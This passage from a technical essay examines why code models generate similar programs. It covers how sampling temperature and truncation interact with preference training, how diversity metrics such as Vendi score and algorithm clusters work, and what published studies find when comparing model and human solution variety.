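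Typicality bias raised the base model's probabilities to the power 3, and a temperature of 0.2 raises the result to the power 5. The exponents multiply to 15, so the tuned model at T = 0.2 has the same distribution as the base model at T = 1/15, or about 0.067. Likewise, the tuned model at T = 1 matches the base model at T = 1/3. An observer who sees samples but doesn't know the temperature can't distinguish the tuned model from the base model sampled at a third of the temperature, even with unlimited data.

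For a general reward r, applying temperature to the optimum of preference training gives

ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y) / (beta × T))

up to rescaling. A low temperature thus does two things at once. It sharpens the reference model, and it acts on the reward as though beta were smaller. With beta at 0.1 and T at 0.2, the effective beta is 0.02. In the version of the example where raters simply prefer the sort 60–40 to everything else, the tuned model's share of 0.975 becomes so close to 1 that a different approach appears about once in six billion draws.

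### Why a generous top-k hardly matters

With only five options, a top-k of 50 removes nothing. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but the result is much the same when one token dominates. If that token has a probability of 0.999, a top-k of 50 can raise it by at most 0.001. Top-k only has a large effect when many more than k tokens have appreciable probability.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reports that the nucleus usually contains between one and about a thousand tokens, so a fixed k is too large at some steps and too small at others. For code, it is mostly too large. Verine and colleagues estimated how many tokens are plausible at a step by counting those needed to reach a given total probability under a strong pretrained model. For programming-contest problems, 90% of the probability fitted into at most about 0.03% of the vocabulary, compared with 3.86%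 for story writing. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size used by the Llama 3.1 models in their experiments, that is at most about 40 tokens for code and about 5,000 for stories. A top-k of 50 would therefore exclude most of the plausible tokens in stories but almost none in code.

Top-k can make the sampled programs less varied if k is small, and at k = 1 it is greedy decoding. But if twenty samples with k at 40 or 50 all give the same program, top-k is unlikely to be the cause.

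### From one token to two hundred

Most of the choices in a real program aren't really open. After `for x in nums`, Python needs a colon, and once a variable is named `largest`, later lines have to use that name. The small token counts for contest problems are consistent with this, but they don't show which positions are open.

The few tokens that determine the algorithm probably come early. An opening such as `first = second = None` for the one-pass solution or `return sorted(` for the sort commits the model to an algorithm, and the rest of the program mostly implements it. If the sampler always picks the same opening, the programs will share an algorithm even if their comments vary.

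Even a small chance of sampling a less likely token at each of the other positions still adds up. Suppose a program has 200 tokens and the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.999 at every step. At T = 1, the chance of sampling the most likely token every time is 0.999^200, or about 0.82. If the probability is 0.98 at each step, that chance is only about 0.02.

Lowering the temperature reverses this almost completely. If the missing 2% belongs to one other token, that token's probability falls to about four in a billion at T = 0.2, and more than 99.9999% of samples use the most likely token at all 200 positions. The remaining variety comes from near ties. A 60–40 choice between two variable names becomes 88–12, and with five such choices in a program, the most likely combination appears only 54% of the time. Low-temperature samples therefore tend to be near-copies with different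 names rather than identical files, because the probabilities were close for the names but not for the algorithm.

### Sharpening tokens is different from sharpening programs

So far the example has treated the approach as one token, which hides a complication. Raising whole programs to the power 1/T would give

P(y)^(1/T) / Z

with a single Z for all programs. The sampler can't do this, because it would have to consider every possible program before writing the first token. It sharpens and rescales at each step instead, and the rescaling number depends on the text so far.

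A low temperature can therefore favour an approach that isn't the model's most common one. Suppose the sort's probability of 0.40 is split between three openings, `return` with 0.15, `unique` with 0.15 and `values` with 0.10, while each of the other approaches has a single opening. The most likely first token is then the one that starts the one-pass solution, with 0.25. At T = 0.2 the one-pass solution's share rises to about 0.79 and the sort's falls to 0.13. At temperature zero the model always writes the one-pass solution, although at T = 1 it writes the sort most often.

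The number of ways to finish a program also affects token-by-token sharpening differently from whole-program sharpening. The earlier case had four sort texts at 0.10 each and 25 one-pass texts at 0.01 each. If the first token fixes the approach, sharpening token by token at T = 0.2 puts the sort ahead by about 10 to 1. Sharpening whole programs would put it ahead by 16,000 to 1, because each one-pass text is much less likely than each sort text.

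Preference training optimises over whole programs, while temperature acts on individual tokens. The result that a tuned model is a base model at a lower temperature therefore holds exactly only when a single token determines the whole program. For real programs it is only approximate, and preference training and a lower temperature can favour different approaches.

### What a higher temperature can bring back

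In the one-token example, raising the temperature can undo typicality bias completely. The bias cubed the base model's shares, and setting T to 3 takes the cube root, which restores the base model's distribution.

Temperature can't undo an ordinary preference in the same way. After the 60–40 preference for the sort, a temperature of about 5.2 brings the sort back down to 0.40, but the other four approaches end up at 0.17, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.13 instead of returning to 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. This happens because temperature evens out the differences that the base model learned from people's code along with those that came from the ratings.

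A worse problem is that the same temperature applies to the forced tokens. Suppose the correct token at a position has a probability of 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 10,000 wrong ones. At T = 1, a program with 200 such positions gets them all right 82% of the time. At T = 1.2, the correct token's probability falls to about 0.986, and the program gets them all right only about 5% of the time. At T = 2, the correct token's probability is 0.24. These numbers are invented, and real tails are less regular, but they show how a temperature too low to recover a rare algorithm can already be high enough to cause syntax errors.

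Truncation helps up to a point. At T = 1.2, a top-p of 0.95 leaves only the correct token at each forced position. At T = 1.5, the correct token's share is 0.82, and top-p lets in thousands of wrong tokens if it is applied after the temperature. Applying top-p first avoids this because it removes the wrong tokens before the temperature can raise their probability. But at the position that decides the approach, it would also remove two of the tuned model's five options, and raising the temperature afterwards can't restore them.

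Verine and colleagues analysed this trade-off using a simple model that is correct at all but two positions. At one, it gives some good tokens too little probability, and at the other, it gives bad tokens a small probability. Raising the temperature helps at the first position and hurts at the second. They proved that quality falls as temperature rises, and that coverage (how much of the target the samples reach) eventually falls too under mild conditions, such as when the vocabulary is much larger than the set of good tokens.

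They then tested Llama 3.1 models on 165 contest problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured quality by pass@1, the share of samples that pass all the tests, and coverage by the gain from pass@1 to pass@100. Raising the temperature increased coverage little or not at all before coverage started to fall. Lowering it improved quality but reduced coverage, except that temperature had no effect on the quality of an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the results of running its code.

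This is good evidence that temperature doesn't help a model solve many more contest problems, but weaker evidence about variety among correct programs. A model that solved every problem at the first attempt, using five different algorithms in turn, would have a pass@1 of 1 and so a coverage of 0 on this measure. Jangra and Muresan counted kinds of correct solution directly and found that a higher temperature added some. The two results are compatible if the extra algorithms mostly appear on problems the model could already solve.

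The result also depends on the model and the task. On simple Python problems, Verine and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model with standard training reached its best coverage, 0.47, at a temperature of 1.6. A version trained with a loss function that rewards coverage reached 0.50 at a temperature of 1, with about the same quality. They conclude that developers have to train for coverage before temperature helps much. That seems right, although the gain here is small.

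Raising the temperature can make a model's output as varied as its training data without making it resemble that data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model's continuations of text matched the variety of its training data at a temperature of about 1.9. But at that temperature, more of the output fell outside the range of the real data, and it scored as less plausible under a separate language model. The experiment used general text. I expect the mismatch to be at least as large in code, where fewer tokens are acceptable at each step.

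Older commercial models show the same trade-off. In *Creative and Correct*, Blyth, Wagner and Treude (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for ten different solutions to each of 164 small Python tasks. Higher temperatures gave more variety and fewer correct programs, while changing top-p between 0.2 and 1 had no notable effect. But their prompt requested all ten solutions in one answer, so the model could take its earlier solutions into account when writing each new one. It can't do that with independent draws, like the twenty in the example.

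### Why output can vary at temperature zero

On a real server, greedy decoding often returns different programs for the same request, even though it involves no random draw.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

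Rounding makes the results vary only when the order of the additions changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that this usually happens because of the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums. The same request sent twice may land in batches of different sizes and get slightly different scores. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because no random number is involved.

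The hardware and number format matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two 16-bit formats on LiveCodeBench coding problems. The probability of the most likely token varied five to eight times as much in BF16 as in FP16, which keeps more significant digits.

Tiny numerical differences change a greedy program only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences across several models and types of GPU, and found them negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. They can therefore change a token where the model has several plausible options, but not one that the preceding code forces. If that token determines the algorithm, a rounding error can switch the program from a sort to a heap, because every later token depends on it.

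Varied output at temperature zero therefore suggests only a near tie between tokens at some step, not that the model has a wide range of solutions. Identical output doesn't show that the range is narrow either, since greedy decoding alone would produce it. Developers can remove the variation with software whose results don't depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt it.

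### Which models still let users set the temperature

Several leading commercial models no longer accept a temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, takes no custom temperature or top-p. It also returns no log probabilities, so users cannot read the model's token probabilities directly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings for the whole GPT-6 family unless they turn reasoning off. They can do so with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

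Anthropic has also restricted these settings. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can do so too. In August Anthropic also removed the three parameters from its Python library. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can set the sampler however they like.

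A reasoning model also chooses its algorithm earlier, because it writes out its reasoning before the program and often states the approach there. The first token of code may then be as predictable as required punctuation, even if several algorithms were still plausible a thousand tokens earlier.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature, so someone who gets twenty nearly identical programs from it can't have caused them by choosing a low temperature. They also can't resample at another setting to see whether the other approaches come back, and without log probabilities they can't check how likely those approaches were.

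## How can the narrowing be measured on a coding benchmark?

To tell a narrow model from a narrow sampler, researchers need many programs from several versions of one model, all drawn with the same settings. This is easiest with open families such as Olmo 3. A coding benchmark supplies the problems, along with tests that decide which programs count as correct. A careful measurement would go roughly like this:

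1. Choose problems that people have solved in more than one way and that are unlikely to be in the training data.
2. Give the same prompt to the base model and to every tuned checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training), and draw 50 to 100 independent programs per problem from each.
3. Sample at T = 1 without top-k or top-p, then repeat at the lower temperature that people actually use.
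4. Run the tests and keep the programs that pass.
5. Strip out comments and any written reasoning, and compare the remaining programs in pairs.
6. For each problem, cut every model's set to the same number of correct programs before scoring it, and average over many random cuts.
7. Score a random sample of correct human solutions in the same programming language in the same way.

Most published studies don't carry out the third step. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, sampled at a temperature of 1 but with a top-p of 0.95, and Jangra and Muresan used the same top-p at a temperature of 0.8. Even that cutoff can make a tuned model look narrower than training made it. In the second-largest-number example, it removes two of the five approaches from the distribution after typicality bias, but none from the base model's distribution.

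Without truncation, a base model at T = 1 writes more broken programs. If it solves a problem one time in ten, 25 correct programs take about 250 draws. Dropping the problems with too few correct programs takes fewer draws but changes the benchmark. When Jangra and Muresan required 25 correct solutions from both people and their best open model, only 412 of 1,000 problems qualified, and those are presumably the easier ones.

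### Comparing text and structure

The most superficial measure is fingerprint overlap, which is related to how plagiarism detectors work. The software splits each program into tokens, takes every run of, for example, four consecutive tokens, and converts each run into a number. The overlap is the share of distinct numbers that two programs have in common. `sorted(set(nums))[-2]` has 11 tokens and therefore eight runs, four of which contain the variable name. If a second program is identical except that it uses `values` instead of `nums`, the two share four of twelve distinct runs, an overlap of one third. If the software first replaces every variable name with the same placeholder, the overlap is 1.

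In *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a related tool, a clone detector that ignores comments, compares tokens and classifies each pair of programs as similar or not at a fixed threshold. Their Sim@K metric is the average similarity over pairs among K samples. CSim@K, the same average over correct programs only, is the right measure here.

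Syntax trees get past layout and naming. A parser turns a program into a tree in which, for example, a loop is a node and the statements inside it are its branches. Karouzos and colleagues cut each tree into fragments up to four levels high and computed

distance = 1 − (fragments in common) / (fragments in either program)

If two programs each have ten distinct fragments and share six, they have 14 distinct fragments between them, and the distance is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the names with placeholders and divided the number of distinct fragments in the two programs by the total number, which gives 14/20, or 0.70, for the same pair. Two identical programs score 0 on the first measure and 0.50 on the second, so syntax-tree scores from different papers aren't comparable. Both measures also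 overstate the difference between programs that use the same algorithm but are written differently, such as when one has a `for` loop and the other a `while` loop.

An embedding model converts each program into a vector, a list of numbers, and similar programs should get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two programs is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the directions match and 1 when they are at right angles. In principle, this distance can be small for two sorting programs that are written differently, but that depends largely on which features of code the embedding model learned to represent.

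The measures can give very different results for the same change. Chon and colleagues raised the temperature of one 7-billion-parameter model from 0.2 to 0.8 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. On a scale where 100 means identical, average similarity fell from 80.5 to 12.7 with the clone detector, from 75.0 to 31.8 with GPT-4 as judge, and from 97.1 to 94.0 with embeddings. That embedding model gives nearly the same vector to all short programs for the same task, so a study that used it alone would have reported almost no change.

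### The Vendi score

An average distance doesn't say how many kinds of program there are. The Vendi score tries to. For K programs, it starts from a K-by-K table of their cosine similarities, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues, which describe how the similarity divides into independent directions and which now sum to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−sum of λ × log λ over the eigenvalues λ)

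The score is 1 when all the programs have the same vector and K when all the vectors are at right angles. Values in between need some caution when read as an "effective number". Suppose every pair among 20 programs has a similarity of 0.83, so the programs differ slightly and uniformly, with no groups. The largest eigenvalue is about 0.84 and the other nineteen are 0.0085 each, which gives a score of 2.5. With 50 such programs the score is 3.0, although the similarity between each pair is unchanged.

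This is why the sixth step of the protocol matters, and why Jangra and Muresan report scores at matched sample sizes. It also means that a Vendi score isn't a count of algorithms. Human solutions have a Vendi score of about 14 on Jangra and Muresan's benchmark. Lee and colleagues count groups of programs that use the same algorithm, and get between 2 and 3 for human solutions on a different benchmark. The problems differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the measures.

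### Counting algorithms

Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct describe the logic of two programs and then judge whether they use the same algorithm. Their clustering procedure picks a program at random, groups it with every program the model matches with it, and repeats with the rest. The result can depend on the order in which programs are picked. If the model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, starting from B gives one cluster, while starting from A gives two.

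Once the clusters exist, two formulas summarise them. Let N be the number of correct programs, s(m) the size of cluster m, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The expected number of distinct algorithms in K draws is

DA@K = sum over clusters of [1 − C(N − s(m), K) / C(N, K)]

The fraction is the chance that K programs picked from the N all miss cluster m, so each bracket is the chance that the cluster turns up at least once. The effective number of algorithms is

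EA = exp(−sum over clusters of p(m) × log p(m)), where p(m) = s(m) / N

Suppose 20 correct programs fall into clusters of 17, 2 and 1. Their shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so the entropy terms are 0.138, 0.230 and 0.150. These add up to 0.518, and the exponential of that is 1.68. For DA@5, any five programs drawn from the 20 must include one from the largest cluster, because only three lie outside it. The chance of including at least one program from the cluster of two is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447, and the chance of including the single program is 0.25. The average number of algorithms is therefore 1 + 0.447 + 0.25, or 1.70.

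| Cluster sizes | DA@1 | DA@5 | DA@10 | DA@20 | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.70 | 2.26 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 7, 7, 6 | 1 | 2.70 | 2.99 | 3 | 2.99 |

Both sets contain three algorithms, but someone who draws five programs from the first will usually see only one or two. EA reflects this without a choice of K. DA@K is more practical because it describes what a given number of samples will contain, and Lee and colleagues also average it over values of K from 1 to 25 into a single score. EA and the Vendi score are closely related. If programs in the same cluster had a similarity of 1 and programs in different clusters had a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues would be the cluster shares and the Vendi score would also be 1.68.

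The first row also shows how unequal sample sizes bias the count. A model with only five correct programs from this pool would average 1.70 algorithms, and one with all 20 would have 3, although both write the same mixture. Dividing by the number of programs reverses the bias, giving 0.34 algorithms per program for the smaller set and 0.15 for the larger. Shypula and colleagues ran into this problem when they counted only valid programs, and switched to comparing pairs.

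### What pass@k can reveal

Most coding benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. With n samples, of which c are correct, the unbiased estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This is one bracket of the DA@K formula, with the correct programs as the cluster. The estimate is unbiased because any k of the n independent samples are also k independent samples from the model, and the formula averages over every way of choosing k samples from the n. The more obvious estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average. With 2 correct programs out of 20 and k = 10, it gives 0.65 instead of 0.76. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

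How much pass@k grows with k partly shows how varied a model's programs are. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, the first still scores 0.5, because its extra attempts repeat the earlier result, while the second scores 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999. If a model writes the same program for a problem every time, its pass@k can't grow with k, since identical programs all pass or all fail.

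The reverse inference, from a high pass@10 to varied programs, is weaker. The second model might write the same sorting algorithm every time and get an index wrong in half its attempts, and its pass@10 would still be 0.999. Pass@k also doesn't distinguish one correct program from another, so it misses any variety among them.

Lee and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each of 50 introductory problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.4. Pass@10 rose up to a temperature of 1 and then declined as more programs failed, while the number of different algorithms among the correct programs mostly kept rising until 1.4, when it fell sharply on problems from one of the two contest sites. Someone who wanted a variety of algorithms would therefore have set the temperature too low if they chose it by pass@10. Pass@k is still worth reporting because it covers the problems with too few correct programs to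 compare.

### How reliable are the judges?

Counting algorithms requires a way to decide whether two programs are alike. Jangra and Muresan tested their own metric more thoroughly than most, with sobering results.

The similarity model is CodeXEmbed, an embedding model for code, trained further on 14,195 pairs of C++ solutions. Two inexpensive commercial models had rated each pair on a four-step scale from "identical" to "very distinct", and a third broke ties. The test set was 700 other pairs, 500 picked at random and 200 from an earlier filtering stage that supplied more borderline cases. Six commercial models rated these pairs, and the majority rating was taken as correct.

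The result is reported as an AUC, which is the chance that the metric gives a higher similarity to a pair the panel considers similar than to a pair it considers different. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The trained metric scored 0.727, up from 0.686 before training, so it still ranks such pairs in the wrong order about 27% of the time. A measure based on program structure, which compares how data and control pass between statements, scored only 0.577. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in the study by Lee and colleagues, did about as well as the untrained embedding model, so the cluster counts are no more reliable.

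Disagreement within the panel explains part of the shortfall. In Jangra and Muresan's earlier trial on 100 pairs, each commercial model scored only about 0.85 against the majority of the other five, so we shouldn't expect a metric to score much higher. A more serious problem is that three of the six panel models had also labelled the training pairs. The improvement from 0.686 to 0.727 may partly reflect how those models tend to label pairs, rather than a better ability to distinguish algorithms.

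A second test avoids this problem by using 30 pairs of Python programs that other researchers assembled by hand. Six pairs use the same procedure but differ in text, such as recursive and iterative versions of one graph search. Another 17 get the same result by different procedures, such as quicksort and bubble sort. The trained metric gave the first group an average similarity of 0.87 and the second 0.65, whereas the untrained model gave 0.97 and 0.89. The wider gap is encouraging, especially since the training used only C++, but 23 pairs are very few. A method that runs both programs and compares their intermediate states separated the groups far better, at 1.00 and 0.46, but it works only when those states can be lined up, which isn't possible for many contest solutions.

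Random errors in single comparisons matter less because a score for 25 programs averages over 300 pairs, but a consistent error doesn't average out. If the metric responds to coding style as well as to the algorithm, solutions by 25 people will score as more varied than 25 samples from one model, even when the algorithms are the same. So I would trust the metric more for comparing two checkpoints of one model than for comparing a model with people.

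Human judges don't reliably agree on whether two programs take the same approach. Lee and colleagues showed graduate students the model's reasoning on 60 pairs of programs and asked whether they agreed. The students accepted 91% of the model's decisions when the two texts were similar and 72% when they were very different. They may have agreed too readily because they saw the model's answer first. Agreement between the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, fell from 0.58 for moderately different texts to 0.25 for very different ones. Some students, for example, counted breadth-first and depth-first search as the same way of traversing a graph. Jangra and Muresan cite this drop as a reason for using model judges, since their C++ solutions differ even more in text.

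The model judge also made mistakes that most programmers would catch. In one problem, the task is to count the possible three-digit passwords when each digit runs from 1 to N. The judge in Lee and colleagues' study classified a program that computes N × N × N and one that lists and counts every combination as the same approach, because both count combinations. Yet it classified another brute-force counting program as a new approach.

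### Variety that comes from errors

Broken programs can make a weak model's output look more varied. Shypula and colleagues found that a base model appeared the most varied of three related models when measured by embedding distance alone, even though very few of its programs ran properly. A program can fail in many more ways than it can work, and each kind of failure gets a different embedding.

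Karouzos and colleagues measure variety twice, once over all 16 samples and once over only the correct ones. The difference between the two figures is variety due to errors, and losing that variety can account for most of an apparent collapse. On HumanEval, the drop after tuning was less than a tenth as large when they counted only correct programs.

Broken programs can raise a diversity score even when the measure filters for quality. The main formula used by Shypula and colleagues compares programs in pairs. It counts a pair as different if both programs work but behave differently, or if only one of them works. It counts two broken programs as the same. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 16 are identical and working and 16 are broken. The mixed pairs make up 256 of the 496 possible pairs, so the model scores 0.52, although it wrote only one distinct working program. If all 32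 programs had been identical and working, it would have scored 0. Their separate analysis of valid programs doesn't have this flaw.

Their study also measures a different kind of variety. The tasks specify an input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and leave the model to decide what to compute from it. Programs count as different when they return different outputs. This measure would be useless on an ordinary benchmark, because all programs that pass the tests return the same outputs on them. So even if tuning raises this kind of variety, the tuned model may still solve any fixed problem in only one way.

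A model with almost no correct programs can look perfectly uniform. On the hardest problems from one contest site, Lee and colleagues report an EA of 1.000 for three open models, all with a pass@10 below 1%. They acknowledge that their measures break down when a problem has fewer than two correct programs.

### Choosing the problems

Easy problems yield plenty of correct programs, but may have only one natural solution. Lee and colleagues found that most of the human solutions they read for introductory problems used the same algorithm. Hard problems often allow more approaches, but weaker models write too few correct programs to compare. Problems of medium difficulty are the most useful, and human solutions help identify them. If 25 people all used the same algorithm, the problem can't reveal narrowing, and including it pulls every model's score toward 1.

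The human sample has to be random for this comparison. Solutions picked for being distinct, like the two per problem in Jangra and Muresan's benchmark, would make human code look more varied than it is.

Overlap with the training data is harder to correct. A model that has seen a benchmark's published solution may repeat it from memory, and that repetition isn't evidence of what raters or tests rewarded. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 post-training data for runs of 13 tokens from each of their 15 evaluation sets. Nine sets had an overlap of 2% or less, including MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. HumanEval was among the other six, which had overlaps of 7% to 30%. The much larger pretraining data, which this search didn't cover, may also contain the benchmark problems.

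HumanEval is also nearly saturated for pass@k. Two of the final Olmo 3 models scored 98.2% and 95.7% at k = 16, a gap of about four of the benchmark's 164 problems. If the problems have more than one reasonable solution, saturation is less of a problem for measures of variety among correct programs, and it even helps by supplying more correct programs to compare.

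## How alike are the programs that released models write?

Jangra and Muresan sampled 50 C++ solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems from each of 24 released models, repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. They kept the programs that passed the tests and computed each problem's Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of program. Human solutions averaged 14.27, while the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.84.

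Those two averages give a ratio of 34%, but the paper's headline figure is about 31%. The difference is probably because the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of programs, and Gemini had about 43 correct programs per problem while people had about 27. When Jangra and Muresan cut both sets to the same size, about 25 programs on average, Gemini scored 4.18 and people scored 13.29, a ratio of 31%.

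Sets of equal size make a fairer comparison, but the resulting ratios still can't rank the models.

| Model | Samples that pass | Programs compared per problem | Model's score | Human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.9% | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.8% | 24.7 | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 21.9 | 4.32 | 11.29 | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 31.4% | 18.5 | 3.22 | 8.79 | 37% |
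| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 11.5 | 3.54 | 5.20 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.9% | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

The tiny Qwen model fails 99% of the time, yet its ratio is the closest to human variety. It solved only 49 problems more than once, presumably easy ones, and often produced very few correct programs for them. A set of two programs has a Vendi score between 1 and 2 whoever wrote them, so small sets push the ratio towards 100%. The 31% is therefore a reasonable summary for the strongest models tested, which produced enough correct programs for a real comparison. Those models came from Google. The other developers' models were all open-weight, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

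The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The average distance between two of Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs was 0.175, or 47% of the 0.374 for people. On the structural measure that agreed least with the panel of judges, the figure was 21%. The distances seem to be on a different scale from the similarities behind the Vendi scores, because 25 programs with an average cosine distance of 0.374 could have a Vendi score of at most about 6. If the scales differ only by a constant factor, the 47% still holds. All three measures put the models well below people, but the estimate of "a third of human variety" depends on which measure is used.

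### A crowd of people and a crowd of models

The human programs come from many authors, while each model's programs come from one distribution. Suppose 100 programmers solve the second-largest-number task in the proportions of the original example, with 40 sorting, 25 using one pass and so on, and each would use the same approach every time. The group's effective number of approaches is 4.3, but each programmer's is 1, the same as for a model that always sorts. None of these studies asked the same people to solve a problem many times, which would be needed to find out whether models repeat themselves more than a person does.

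For some questions, it is still right to compare a model's samples with programs by many different people. A base model learns from code by a great many programmers, and if it reproduced the proportions in that code, its samples would be about as varied as their programs. A project that replaces 25 contributors with 25 samples from one model also loses the variety among those contributors, however repetitive each one was.

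A pool of different models is more comparable to a group of human programmers than a single model is. When Jangra and Muresan drew programs from all 24 models together, in sets matched in size to the human ones, the score was 6.69. They compare this with Gemini's 4.84 at one point, but that figure uses all of Gemini's correct programs. The best score for a single model at matched sizes was 4.32, so pooling adds more than two points but still leaves the score far below the human one. The 24 models are hardly independent, though, since they include four versions of Gemma 4 and three of Code Llama.

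The models also tend to agree on which algorithm to use. Each problem had two human reference solutions, and the more popular an approach was among people, the more the models favoured it, with an average correlation of 0.695. This correlation would appear whether the models had only learned how common each approach is in human code or later training had exaggerated those proportions, so it can't show which happened.

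Lee and colleagues had found earlier that pooling programs from different models helps on some problems and not others. They combined programs from a Qwen model, a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o on introductory problems from APPS, a benchmark collected from programming sites. On Codeforces problems, pooling raised the effective number of algorithms from 1.72 for the best single model to 1.92, compared with 2.31 for people. On AtCoder problems, it raised the number only from 1.55 to 1.56, compared with 2.08 for people. The AtCoder problems may have one obvious solution that all three models find.

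*DivAlgo* probably overstates how varied human code is in general, because it includes only problems for which Jangra and Muresan found two human solutions that their judges considered different. This excludes functions with one natural solution. They also reduced a median of 185 human submissions per problem to a pool of about 25, and the paper doesn't seem to explain how. If the filter that picked the reference solutions for being far apart also influenced that pool, the human score is too high.

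### How much the prompt changes

Raising the temperature adds some variety, but much less than changing the prompt does. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.2, the Vendi score of Phi-4's correct programs rose from 1.89 to 3.85, while the model's pass rate fell from 33.5% to 27.6%. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 3.83 to 5.31 with almost no loss in correctness.

Jangra and Muresan also tried two ways of prompting for variety. In verbalized sampling, the model writes five solutions in a single reply. In what they call iterative generation, the model is given its earlier solutions and has to write one with a fundamentally different algorithm, up to five in a row. They repeated each procedure ten times to get 50 programs.

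| Model | Same prompt 50 times | Five per reply | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.75 | 8.88 | 10.97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.64 | 5.97 | 7.00 |
| Phi-4 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 4.31 |

The strongest model gained the most, and its pass rate fell only from 76.8% to 74.2%. Phi-4's fell from 31.4% to 24.0%, perhaps because, as a weaker model, it knew fewer alternative algorithms it could implement correctly.

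The paper's best result is for Gemma 4 31B with iterative generation, which reached 70.5% of human variety on the 412 problems for which both people and the model had at least 25 correct solutions. On all the problems that the model solved at least twice, comparing equal-sized sets of solutions, the ratio was 66%. The comparison also favors the model, since nobody showed people the other solutions and asked them for something new.

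A higher Vendi score doesn't guarantee that the new programs use the approaches people use, so Jangra and Muresan also checked whether the samples included both reference approaches. When the two differed in overall approach, ten ordinary samples from Gemma 4 31B included both on 28% of problems, compared with 61% for ten iterative samples and 70% for ten human solutions. When they differed only in data structure, the figures were 10%, 23% and 80%. When the prompt named the approach that a model didn't normally choose, the share of programs matching it rose only from 15% to 35%. The prompt gave only short labels such as "greedy" and "prefix sum", so vague instructions may explain some of the failures.

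In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) added a cue to the prompt without naming any algorithm. The cue might say that speed matters, describe the model as a junior developer, or mention a meaningless project name. They ran 46,535 generations on 11 tasks with 15 model configurations, mostly at a temperature of zero, and classified each program's algorithm from its syntax tree.

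In one check, they sent six prompts 20 times each to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. For each of the twelve pairs of prompt and model, all 20 programs used the same algorithm. Without a cue, both models computed Fibonacci numbers by keeping only the last two values, and both visited the nodes of a tree by recursion. When the prompt said that memory was scarce, both switched to Morris traversal for the tree, a less familiar method that needs no stack. When the prompt described the model as a computer science professor, Claude switched to matrix exponentiation for Fibonacci, while GPT-4o kept its usual method.

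So a model can give twenty identical answers even when it can write several algorithms and will use another one just as consistently if the prompt changes slightly. At a temperature of zero, we can infer little about the learned probabilities from this agreement alone. The switch is more informative because it shows that the model's choice of algorithm depends on the circumstances the prompt describes, as a programmer's often does.

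Meaningless cues, such as random identifiers, team names and colour themes, changed how often a model chose an algorithm by 26 percentage points on average, with a median of zero. Narula and colleagues count a shift of more than 15 points as an effect, and 48% of the comparisons for these cues exceeded it. But chance alone could produce a shift that large, because they ran each cue only five times per model and task, so one unusual run counts as 20 points. Each comparison also took the largest difference among nine or ten cue values, or about 50 runs. If a model departed from its usual algorithm in 2% of runs, whatever the cue, about 60% of comparisons would include at least one unusual run, which is enough to pass the threshold. A near tie between two algorithms would produce much larger differences by chance. Such variation is plausible, since the same prompt gave more than one algorithm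 in 16.5% of cases at a temperature of zero.

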